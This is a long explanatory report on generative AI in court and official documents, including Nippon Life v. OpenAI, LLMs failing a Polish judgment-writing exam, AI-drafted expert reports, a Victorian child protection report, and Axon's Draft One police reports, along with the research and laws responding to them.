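Nippon Life filed its suit in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. It did not sue Dela Torre. It makes three claims against OpenAI:

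- **Interference with a contract:** OpenAI, through ChatGPT, knowingly induced her to break the settlement.
- **Abuse of process:** she used the courts to punish the insurer, and OpenAI helped her do it.
- **Unlicensed practice of law:** ChatGPT gave her legal advice and drafted her court papers without a licence.

The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that stops OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

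Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI relies on a chatbot's false statement that it held a licence. Nippon Life does not allege that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer, so its third claim concerns what ChatGPT did. Illinois courts define the practice of law broadly enough to include preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients". People may represent themselves without a licence, but that exemption does not cover anyone who helps them. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), the case would be straightforward if an unlicensed friend had given Dela Torre the same help.

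In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases was the right person to decide whether her arguments were proper.

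Personhood matters because, under the law Nippon Life relies on, "no person" may practise without a licence. Illinois also has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers this law the obvious fit, but Nippon Life did not use it.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as an aid to people without lawyers while describing it as a mere predictor of words. Those positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a book of legal forms understands nothing and still helps people represent themselves. Unlike ChatGPT, though, a book cannot read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that her lawyer is manipulating her.

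Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, regardless of what ChatGPT can know or intend. The interference claim still looks difficult because it requires that OpenAI knew about the settlement. Dela Torre had told ChatGPT about it, and the insurer alleges that OpenAI also knew because it monitors chats. But even if OpenAI monitors chats for safety, its employees may never have read hers.

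On 29 October 2025, after many of the filings had been made, OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, told Bayles that the new terms will probably protect the company in cases involving later users. It is less clear why they should count against an insurer that never agreed to them. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it in October 2026.

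### Three judgments written for a Polish exam

The judge who rejected Dela Torre's motion knew what a sound motion looks like. In Poland, experts in public procurement law marked AI-written judgments that looked much more professional than that motion. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber (also called the National Board of Appeal), which decides disputes over public contracts.

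The exam has a multiple-choice test and a two-hour written paper, in which candidates read the facts of a case and write a judgment. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, took the 2025 exam under the same time limits as the human candidates. The researchers submitted the models' first attempts without corrections. Unlike the humans, the models could search past judgments and legal commentary. The official examiners marked the papers.

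| Part of the written paper | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (out of 20) | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Reasoning (10) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| **Total (100, pass mark 50)** | **37** | **30** | **8** |

All three failed, and the examiners would have disqualified each for fundamental errors regardless of its total score. Claude cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1 relied on provisions already mentioned in the question, added irrelevant past rulings, and built its analysis around a legal problem that was not in the case.

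GPT-4.1 had the clearest gap between form and content, scoring 18 out of 20 for construction and zero for its use of the law. Even the examiners initially had the impression of a valid judgment, and one remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Karp and colleagues call the two larger models' style exceptionally good, but the marks were more modest and the examiners found the models' legal vocabulary limited. Bielik's paper also looked wrong, because it lacked a complete header and the judges' signatures.

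The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the papers using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. It gave them 88, 90 and 85, with each paper getting 28 out of 30 for the use of legal provisions. Its marks for language and style were much closer to the examiners', so its errors were mainly in assessing the law.

The experiment covered only one case and three papers, too few to show how often models make such errors. Stronger models have since replaced all the models tested, so the marks are a poor guide to what a model could write in late 2026. Better models should make fewer legal errors, but readers may have less reason to look for the ones that remain.

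### The case for helping people without lawyers

Few people who use a chatbot to write court papers are reviving a case they settled. Americans have no general right to a lawyer in civil cases, and many can't afford one. According to Bayles, the Legal Services Corporation reported in 2022 that it received 1.9 million requests for help a year and turned down half of them for lack of resources. People without lawyers often face banks, landlords or the government. Pierga notes that people without lawyers filed half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025.

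Courts read these litigants' papers generously but expect them to follow the same rules as lawyers. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, told Pierga that when he worked for a judge he saw people who could not make arguments in the way courts require. A tenant with a good defence might lose because she never states it in a form the judge can use. A chatbot that turns her account into a proper answer to the landlord's claim helps both her and the court.

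Borrowed authority is also a smaller problem here than with a psychological assessment, because nobody needs a licence or an examination to file a motion in their own case. The filer should make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law before filing, and a judge will test both. But a chatbot makes it easy to skip that inquiry, and someone without legal training may not know which parts to check.

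ChatGPT can also leave out steps that are not part of the document. Dela Torre asked the court to sanction Nippon Life's lawyer, but the complaint alleges that she did not give him the 21 days' notice that the rules require. Missing a step like this can make a motion fail even if it has all the right headings.

People who work on access to justice disagree about how to weigh this. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts told Bayles that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, thinks policymakers should compare an imperfect tool with what people would otherwise have, which may be nothing. That comparison is right for a tenant who would otherwise face a landlord's lawyer alone, but it doesn't help much with Dela Torre, whose lawyer had already given the correct answer.

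The use of AI in court papers is growing. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026. Such signs are not proof, and software that flags AI writing can be wrong. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage companies also describe a wave of suits with fabricated citations and debunked arguments, though these lawyers see only the cases brought against their clients.

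These figures measure how many people file with AI, but the important question is how they fare. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar cases with and without AI to their end, and count both the good claims that succeeded and the bad ones that someone had to pay to defeat.

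## Expert reports written with AI and signed by experts

Dela Torre needed no qualifications to file her motions, but a court treats an expert report as evidence only if it accepts the author as an expert. An expert can still submit a chatbot's text as their own. Between 2024 and 2026, a surgeon in Germany, a Stanford professor and an engineering consultant in Texas each signed a report that, by their own admission or in the court's view, a chatbot had helped to write. Checking their credentials would not have revealed the chatbot's role, because the credentials were real.

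### How courts test an expert

Suppose an engineer believes that a faulty gas detector caused an explosion. A court will want to know whether she is qualified, meaning that she has training or experience with gas detectors and not just engineering in general. It will also look at how she worked out the cause and whether she applied that method properly to the facts, such as the building's repair records. The other side's lawyer can then cross-examine her. In American civil cases, this often happens first at a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial.

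Federal judges in the US check an expert's qualifications, method and application of that method under Rule 702 before a jury hears the expert. Some state courts use the older Frye test, which requires that specialists in the field generally accept the method. German judges usually appoint the expert themselves, so they check work that they ordered.

A language model can write suitable text for each part of an expert report: a paragraph on the expert's experience, a description of a standard method and a discussion of the facts. It helps less in cross-examination, where the expert has to explain choices that the model may have made.

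### A surgeon's opinion in Darmstadt

The Regional Court in Darmstadt had asked a professor of oral and maxillofacial surgery for a medical opinion. He sent a very short report and an invoice for €2,374.50. In November 2025 the court refused to pay him anything (case 19 O 527/16). According to heise online's *Court cancels fee*, the judges put "expert opinion" in quotation marks and were convinced that AI had generated essential parts of it. They relied on several signs:

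- The report named the professor himself, with his full address, as the recipient of the court's order.
- It consisted almost entirely of main clauses, with identical sentence openings.
- It repeated file numbers and dates in an unusual way.
- It contained half a sentence confirming that a particular engineer's preliminary work would be considered. The judges took this for a remnant of the professor's adjustments to his prompt.
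- It read like a generic summary of the case file.

Some of these signs are weak. Many people write monotonous sentences, especially when they want to finish a report quickly. The stray half-sentence is better evidence because it reads like a reply to an instruction. But a few minutes of editing could have removed all the stylistic signs, and a newer model might not have produced them.

The report had worse problems that would have mattered whoever wrote it. The professor had apparently not examined the plaintiff, and he referred to an accident that never happened. He was qualified, but the report failed the test of application because he had no findings of his own to apply his expertise to.

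The court's main legal ground was the duty of personal performance. A court pays for the judgement of the person it chose, so that person has to do the work. An expert who leaves a significant part of it to a machine or to someone else, without disclosing this and taking responsibility, loses the right to a fee. IWW's *Das auf der Grundlage von KI erstellte Gutachten vor Gericht*, a notice for German damage assessors, says that AI produced the report and that someone other than the appointed expert had used it. When the court asked about this, the expert, a professor, replied vaguely that the overall responsibility remained his, but the judges still doubted that he was the author.

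The judges accepted that experts may use digital tools if they declare them and still carry out the assignment. Even without the suspicion of AI, they would have paid for at most four hours, because the report had only a page and a half of substantive discussion. Going by its file number, the lawsuit began in 2016, and the report did not move it forward.

### Invented sources in a declaration about deepfakes

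In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota, false citations revealed that an expert's declaration contained AI-generated text. The plaintiffs were challenging a state law against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) made to injure a political candidate or influence an election. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, who directs the Stanford Social Media Lab and studies AI and disinformation. The Expert Witness Institute's *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* notes that two of the academic articles Hancock cited did not exist. The declaration also gave the wrong authors for a third.

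Hancock made a small mistake while using GPT-4o to help with a first draft. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) explains that he typed "[cite]" in three places where he meant to add a source later. GPT-4o filled the gaps with invented references, including one attributed to Hancock himself, and he did not notice. Like an empty heading in a psychological assessment, a placeholder can lead a model to invent content.

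Hancock signed the declaration, due on 1 November 2024, under penalty of perjury. Within three weeks he faced public accusations of using AI. Ellison then asked to replace the declaration with a corrected one, 26 days after the deadline. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) opposed the request in a brief, arguing that Hancock's account was self-defeating because he claimed to have "extensively" edited a text that still contained sources nobody could find.

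Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration on 10 January 2025. She wrote that the expert's citation of false sources "shatters his credibility with this court" (Law360, *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*, 2025).

Credentials and an oath let a judge rely on an expert without repeating his research, which makes sense only if he has checked what he signed. Three bad citations showed that Hancock had not. If they had simply been deleted, the judge couldn't have told which other sentences had also gone unchecked. Rejecting the whole declaration may still seem harsh, since nobody doubted Hancock's qualifications, and he knew the research, agreed with the three claims that lacked sources, and could probably have found real articles to support them.

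The threat of perjury offered little protection here because Hancock seems to have believed his declaration was accurate. Of the usual tests, the declaration failed the one for basis, because some of the literature it claimed to rely on did not exist.

Law360 reports that Provinzino criticized experts and lawyers who "abdicate their independent judgment and critical thinking skills". She did not fault Hancock for using AI in research. Ellison's office said it had not known about the fake citations. According to Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*, the judge added that the reasonable inquiry Rule 11 requires of lawyers may now include asking their experts whether they used AI.

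Another court was more lenient in May 2025. An expert for the AI company Anthropic had submitted a citation with invented details, but it linked to a real article. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) reports that the court struck out only the paragraph containing the citation, but said the error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration. The difference makes sense because a reader could follow the link and check whether the article supported the claim.

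### "Show how 3M is 0% at fault"

On 24 January 2020, leaking flammable gas exploded at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, killing three people and wrecking nearby homes. Federal investigators traced the leak to a degraded, poorly crimped hose. People who lost homes sued 3M and others, alleging that 3M had not properly serviced the factory's gas detectors. 3M hired Autenrieth, a consultant at Knighthawk Engineering, to write an independent report. He charged $90,000 for the 30-page report, at $475 an hour.

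Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) describes how a lawyer for the plaintiffs found a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked like AI output. The lawyers paused Autenrieth's deposition for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, and he returned with 350 pages.

Koebler (2026), in *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’*, quotes prompts in which Autenrieth asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would defend 3M's standard of care and "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding". He also wanted the report to show how well his background suited him to give the opinion, according to Irish Legal News' *Expert witness’ exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*. In another exchange, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

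The plaintiffs' lawyers say ChatGPT wrote more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Autenrieth conceded at trial that ChatGPT had written most of the text, but he stood by his credentials.

An invented fact can be checked, like the nonexistent articles Hancock cited, but a report written towards a fixed conclusion may mislead without containing a single false sentence. Suppose a maintenance company inspected a detector every month but ignored a warning light. A report could list every inspection accurately, spend ten pages on the hose that leaked, and never mention the light. Checking its references would reveal no errors. The report is misleading because its conclusion was fixed before it was written, and the finished text doesn't show that.

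The prompt records what the author wanted before the reasons existed. The citation overlay had raised the suspicion of AI, but the plaintiffs needed the logs to learn anything about the 0%.

In Autenrieth's defence, experts hired by one side usually know which answer that side wants, and some slant their reports without AI. He could also have investigated the explosion properly, concluded that 3M was blameless, and only then asked ChatGPT to write it up. The prompt about 3M's fault doesn't rule this out, but the question about the photographs makes it less plausible, since someone who had finished investigating the detectors should not have needed ChatGPT to identify the equipment.

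The report therefore failed mainly on method, because an instruction to arrive at zero is not a way to determine who was at fault, whatever procedure the report described. The photographs also cast doubt on his qualifications, the only thing he still defended.

Cross-examination normally exposes problems like these in the other side's expert, but here 3M tried to have its own expert disqualified, and the plaintiffs called him to the stand. In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded more than $61 million, a verdict 3M plans to appeal. It would be wrong to credit the prompts with that result. *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* (Casady, 2026) reports that the jurors had told the court four times that they were deadlocked at nine to three. *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion* (Martínez, 2026) reports that two other decisions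 had also found 3M partly responsible, while a jury in May had cleared the company.

### Getting hold of the prompts

The plaintiffs in Houston were lucky that a revealing document was in the file. In a similar Utah case about medical billing, *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, the expert's own side learned only at his deposition that he had generated his report with ChatGPT. An expert who removed the traces of AI use more carefully might never have been asked about it.

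A ruling from November 2026 could make it routine for experts to disclose their AI prompts. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she used "AI as a sieve". Her research assistant had GPT-4o search a large set of documents for those worth her attention. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that Judge Vernon Oliver treated the prompts as part of the basis of her opinions. Federal rules require experts to disclose that basis with their reports, and the group has until 18 December 2026 to hand over the prompts.

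Establishing what an expert asked an AI tool may be difficult when nobody kept a complete record of the prompts. In one case, an expert could not remember what he had asked. The court, which applied the Frye test, required lawyers to disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025).

Oliver's decision does not bind other judges, and experts may adapt to it. An expert who expects the opposing lawyer to read his prompts will not type "0% at fault". He might ask for "a balanced analysis of the causes", reject every draft that blames his client, and end up with the same report. A full log would still show the rejected drafts, but the lawyer would have to read all of it to notice the pattern.

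### Proposed Rule 707

The US judiciary has considered a new rule for AI evidence, but it would not have affected any of these reports because it covers AI output that a party offers without an expert. Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, such output would have to pass the tests in Rule 702 if a court would treat the same content from a human as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted the rule, gives the example of a witness who reports a facial recognition match after having merely "pressed the button". Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI.

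The law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees the same gap. In his example, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No current evidence rule squarely forbids this testimony. The PDF named "Assessment" from the hypothetical custody dispute would raise the same problem if the mother offered it without a psychologist. But state courts hear custody cases, so a federal rule would apply to them only if states adopted it.

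The comment period on the proposal closed in February 2026, and the responses were mixed. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, and the Justice Department opposed it. Some critics feared that it would encourage people to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the answer of Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, that "the status quo already allows this". The American Civil Liberties Union, among others, told the committee that such evidence already appears, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

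In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to refer to "artificial intelligence". The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would require the party offering that output to warn the other side in advance. But the committee did not recommend adopting the draft. In June the body above the committee sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, and a symposium on whether the rule is needed was set for 15 October.

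Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Should AI write any of a psychiatric report?

Forensic psychiatrists have less to test their conclusions against than engineers, who can sometimes examine wreckage, because much of the psychiatrists' evidence is what a person said and how that person behaved while saying it. Hudon proposes that AI should work "around the report" and that the psychiatrist should write it.

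Experts should use AI only for tasks where someone can check the output. A model may index the file, transcribe interviews and build a chronology, because a date, for example, can be looked up in the hospital record. It should not propose what caused an illness, whether a defendant is faking symptoms or how dangerous he is, because no document contains the answer. The psychiatrist would also keep a record of the model, the prompts, the source documents and what she accepted or rejected. The Academy of Experts, a professional body, likewise treats an AI-generated opinion as an extreme risk and having AI write a whole report as a clear breach of an expert's duties. New South Wales goes further and requires a court's permission before an expert drafts any part of a report with generative AI.

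Two of the tasks that Hudon allows are less safe than they look. One is summarising and sorting records. A psychiatrist who reads only the documents a model picks out may never see a nurse's note that contradicts her conclusion. Judge Oliver recognises this problem in the ruling, which treats the choice of documents as part of the basis for the opinion. The other is polishing the language once the opinion is settled. Hudon warns that small changes of wording can alter how certain a report sounds or how much blame it assigns, and a judge may act on either when reading a psychiatric report.

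Supporters of disclosed drafting can start from Hudon's concession that the fair comparison is with real psychiatrists, who also leave things out and lean towards the side that hired them. In one of the studies he cites, GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, invented slightly less than doctors did when writing hospital discharge summaries (0.23 errors per summary against 0.31), although it left out about twice as much. If a psychiatrist interviews the defendant, reaches her opinion, has a model draft the report and then checks each sentence against her notes, it is hard to name a test that she fails. If she also hands over the prompts, the other side learns more about how she worked than it would from a report she typed alone.

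Courts have shown some sympathy for this view. The judges in Darmstadt and Minnesota both accepted that experts may use AI, and guidance from Canada's Federal Court asks experts to disclose it in their summary of methods. *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025) describes a 2025 lawsuit over an allegedly defective axe, in which a federal court in New York refused to exclude an expert who had thought of a safer design and then used ChatGPT to confirm the idea.

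Disclosure helps only if somebody reads what the expert discloses. The plaintiffs in Houston had tens of millions of dollars at stake and lawyers with the time to read 350 pages of chats. A parent without a lawyer, or a defendant whose lawyer has dozens of other clients, might not benefit from the same logs. This is a good reason to be stricter about psychiatric reports than about engineering reports in large commercial cases.

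The other worry is that a fluent draft changes the opinion of the person who checks it. Hudon acknowledges that few studies have directly examined AI in forensic psychiatry reports, and that he inferred some of his advice from neighbouring fields. Researchers could test for this effect by giving psychiatrists the same case file, providing only some of them with an AI draft that leans towards the wrong conclusion, and comparing the opinions the two groups sign.

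## Official assessments: a child protection report and AI-drafted police reports

Child protection workers and police officers routinely write reports for courts. Unlike the surgeon in Darmstadt, these officials or their colleagues had usually investigated the matter themselves. The problem is that officials signed reports whose wording was generated by a model.

### A doll as evidence of good parenting

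In the Australian state of Victoria, child protection workers who believe a child is unsafe at home can apply to the Children's Court. They support the application with a Protection Application Report, which covers the risks to the child, the family's strengths and the worker's judgement of whether the parents can keep the child safe. The court uses it to decide whether the child needs protection and what order to make, which can range from a formal promise to the court to long-term care.

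Around September 2023, a worker used ChatGPT to draft one of these reports about a young child whose parents both faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, published its findings a year later in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*.

According to one passage of the report, the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage treated the same doll as a notable strength, because the parents had supported the child's development by providing "age-appropriate toys". The report also referred to sexually violent behaviour as "alleged misconduct".

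The department that employed the worker had no access to the prompts, so how ChatGPT arrived at this is partly guesswork. These reports have a section for a family's strengths and protective factors. If the worker's notes mentioned a toy, a model filling in that section would probably write a sentence about toys and child development, because such sections often contain one. The doll existed, unlike an invented test score or court case, so someone who checked only whether each object in the report was real would have found nothing wrong.

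### Why the worker used ChatGPT, and how a lawyer noticed

The worker told the department that ChatGPT saved time and helped to present work more professionally, for instance by turning dot points into full paragraphs, which is a common use of chatbots. Under the department's writing guide, however, reports should be clear and concise, so the polish made this one worse by the profession's standard. A plain list with the doll under "risks" would have been more useful to the court.

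The worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week after it went to the court, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it and suspected that ChatGPT had been used, because the language was unusual and the risk assessment seemed inadequate. The department later found American spelling, over-elaborate phrasing and some sentences that made no sense.

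So the report's style revealed the use of AI because it didn't fit the genre. As with the surgeon's report in Darmstadt, a little editing could have removed most of these signs, but it might have left the passage about the doll unchanged.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names, partly because someone trying to save time would be unlikely to take every name out and put it back afterwards. The worker resigned.

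The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change the department's decisions or the court's, probably because the court had already removed the child from the parents under interim orders and the lawyer spotted the problems quickly. The errors would have been more dangerous for a child who still lived at home and whose file no lawyer read closely.

Senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year. They found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, though none where it had distorted the risk to a child as badly. They often couldn't tell AI text from ordinary poor work, and sometimes disagreed with each other. One of the suspect passages described a family home with empty pizza boxes, mildew on the bathroom walls and air "heavy with a musty odor". These details are useful evidence if a worker saw and smelled all that, but a reader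 can't tell from the passage whether the worker instead typed "house very messy" and ChatGPT made up the rest about a real family.

### What happened to the ban

On 3 September 2024, OVIC's deputy commissioner ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use AI text tools such as ChatGPT for work. The department also had to block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and the writing aid Grammarly, and look out for similar ones. It had to stop these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot as well. The deputy commissioner thought guidance alone could not manage the risk, since nearly 900 of the department's employees had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Ten of them replied when the department emailed to ask how they used such tools.

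The department accepted that it had breached two privacy principles, but it called the case an isolated incident and claimed that OVIC had not found any staff using AI to write content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found staff doing this.

The order required the department to keep the blocks in place until 5 November 2026. The department could have applied to lift them sooner, but OVIC's page on the case recorded no change as of August 2026. Unless OVIC has since renewed the order, the department no longer has to keep the blocks. The order gave no end date for the instruction to staff, and the privacy principles still apply.

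OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) still cites the case, and warns that entering personal information into a public chatbot may breach several of the principles. A companion document, OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), covers tools that an organisation provides to its staff. Such a tool could keep a family's details away from an outside company, but it could make the same mistake about the doll. In its reply to OVIC, the department acknowledged that poorly checked output poses a significant risk even when the tool is secure and approved.

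### How Draft One turns a recording into a police report

The Victorian worker used ChatGPT without the department's approval. Many American police departments, by contrast, have bought or tested software that drafts reports for their officers. The best known is Draft One, which Axon, the world's largest maker of police body cameras, launched in April 2024. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* and a July 2025 investigation by EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) describe how it works:

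1. The officer's camera records an encounter, and Axon's software turns the audio into a transcript within minutes.
2. The officer logs in and chooses one of 12 types of crime, its severity, and whether there was an arrest.
3. Axon sends the transcript and these choices to a version of the model behind ChatGPT, along with instructions that the officer doesn't see. The model writes a narrative from the audio and makes no use of the video.
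4. The officer edits the draft, and fills in or deletes the blanks that the software has left in brackets.
5. The officer signs a statement that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed it and made any edits needed to match their own recollection.
6. The officer copies the text into the department's records system. When the officer closes the window, the draft disappears.

In a sample draft from Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, an officer stops a driver for speeding near a school. Where the report should explain how the officer knew the car's speed, the draft has "[INSERT method of speed determination]". This design is sensible because it leaves a gap for a person to deal with instead of inventing an answer, but an officer in a hurry can delete the placeholder. Axon says it can also plant errors to catch officers who don't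 read the draft, although it told one police department about a bug that had let officers get around such safeguards at least three times.

An Axon product manager told an audience that the company doesn't store Draft One's original draft, "and that's by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF objects that a word processor doesn't suggest any of the content. Any mistake in a report typed entirely by an officer is the officer's, but with Draft One nobody can tell afterwards whether a false sentence came from the officer or the software.

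Even finding the reports can be hard. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not list which reports were written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one".

### Are the reports any better?

In Axon's own study, 24 reviewers with backgrounds in law enforcement, criminal law, or equity and inclusion rated 59 ordinary police reports and 59 written with Draft One, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the Draft One reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). The two kinds scored about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

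Axon ran the study and chose the reports from customers who had agreed to share data. Axon credits the results partly to calibration that "ensures" the narratives "remain factual and reliable", but none of the five ratings it asked reviewers to give measured accuracy or reliability.

*A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2026) did address accuracy. Ninety-two senior officers, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years, made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomised trial. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One. The reviewers were no better than chance at identifying them.

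The raters found no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. The accuracy gap would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The AI-assisted reports also used longer words and were harder to read, which fits the "college essay" in the paper's title.

The accuracy finding deserves some caution. It reflects how accurate the reports seemed to reviewers, not a count of errors against the recordings. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time in any single rating, and more often in at least one of the six ratings the researchers compared. All six were worse for the AI-assisted reports, but a reviewer who distrusts a report will probably mark it down on several ratings at once. With only 20 AI-assisted reports, a repeat of the study could easily find a larger or smaller gap.

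It is more troubling that reviewers approved about 22% of each kind of report, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones lower for accuracy. The ACLU takes the study as a sign that experienced police managers see through polished AI writing. Their ratings support this, but a report goes forward when a supervisor approves it, and the reviewers' doubts made no difference to approval.

### The trial that found no time saved

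Police departments mostly buy these tools to save time. Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said that his or her department, which was testing Draft One, had cut the time spent writing reports by 82%. Adams and colleagues tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured how long each of 755 reports took from opening to submission.

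They found no significant difference. In the main analysis, the Draft One group was about 30 minutes faster per report, but a few extremely long reports made that figure too uncertain to rely on. Nearly all reports took under four hours. Among these, the usual time was 51 minutes, and Draft One added two. The margin of error on that comparison allows for a saving of about six minutes at most, whereas an 82% cut would have saved more than 40.

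One likely reason is that the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers also fill in separate entries for every person and item of evidence, and Draft One did not do that for them. Another is the time it takes to check a draft. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, found that reviewing the text took up the time they had saved by generating it.

Officers may not notice any of this. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led both studies, discusses them in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of Just Science, a podcast funded by the US Department of Justice. He says that about half of the officers who used Draft One in Manchester believed it had saved them time. The Manchester police department decided not to buy it. The quoted price for Draft One alone was about 11% of what the department had left after paying its staff.

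The trial covered one department and an early version of the product, which used GPT-4. A later version might do better, though newer tools don't always improve on older ones. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) relays emails from officers in Lafayette who tried Form One, an Axon product that fills in the separate entries. One officer said a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because there were so many errors to correct. Axon replied that Lafayette had been given early access to the tool.

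### What California and Utah require

Until October 2025, Utah was the only state that required police to disclose their use of AI in reports, according to Policing Insight. According to EFF, Utah's law, SB 180, requires a disclaimer on any report that contains AI-generated content and requires the officer to certify that they checked the report for accuracy. California's governor signed a stricter law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025.

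California's Penal Code section 13663 has applied since January 2026. A police report written even partly with AI must name the program and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The notice can go on every page or in the body of the text, but a single notice in the body could get lost if someone copies only a few pages. The officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

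More importantly, the department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the draft was based on. A defence lawyer who obtains the draft can see what the officer changed. EFF concluded in July 2025 that Draft One could not meet this requirement because it saved no drafts. To use Draft One lawfully in California, a department now needs a version that saves drafts or another way to keep them.

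Outsiders can't easily judge whether departments comply. The law requires departments to adopt a policy and keep records, but it doesn't require them to publish the records or report on them to anyone. Most evidence of compliance will probably come from individual cases, when a lawyer asks for a first draft and the department either produces it or can't.

The law has two notable gaps. It applies only to AI that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so an officer who typed dot points into ChatGPT and asked for paragraphs, as the Victorian worker did, would seem to fall outside it. It also doesn't require departments to keep or reveal the vendor's instructions to the model, which vendors regard as trade secrets. Adams argues that these instructions shape a document that can lead to someone losing their freedom, and that even the officer who signs it can't see them.

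### Signing words that a model chose

Under SB 524, the AI's first draft does not count as the officer's statement, but the final report does. If the officer signs the draft without changing anything, only the signature turns the same words into a police officer's account of events.

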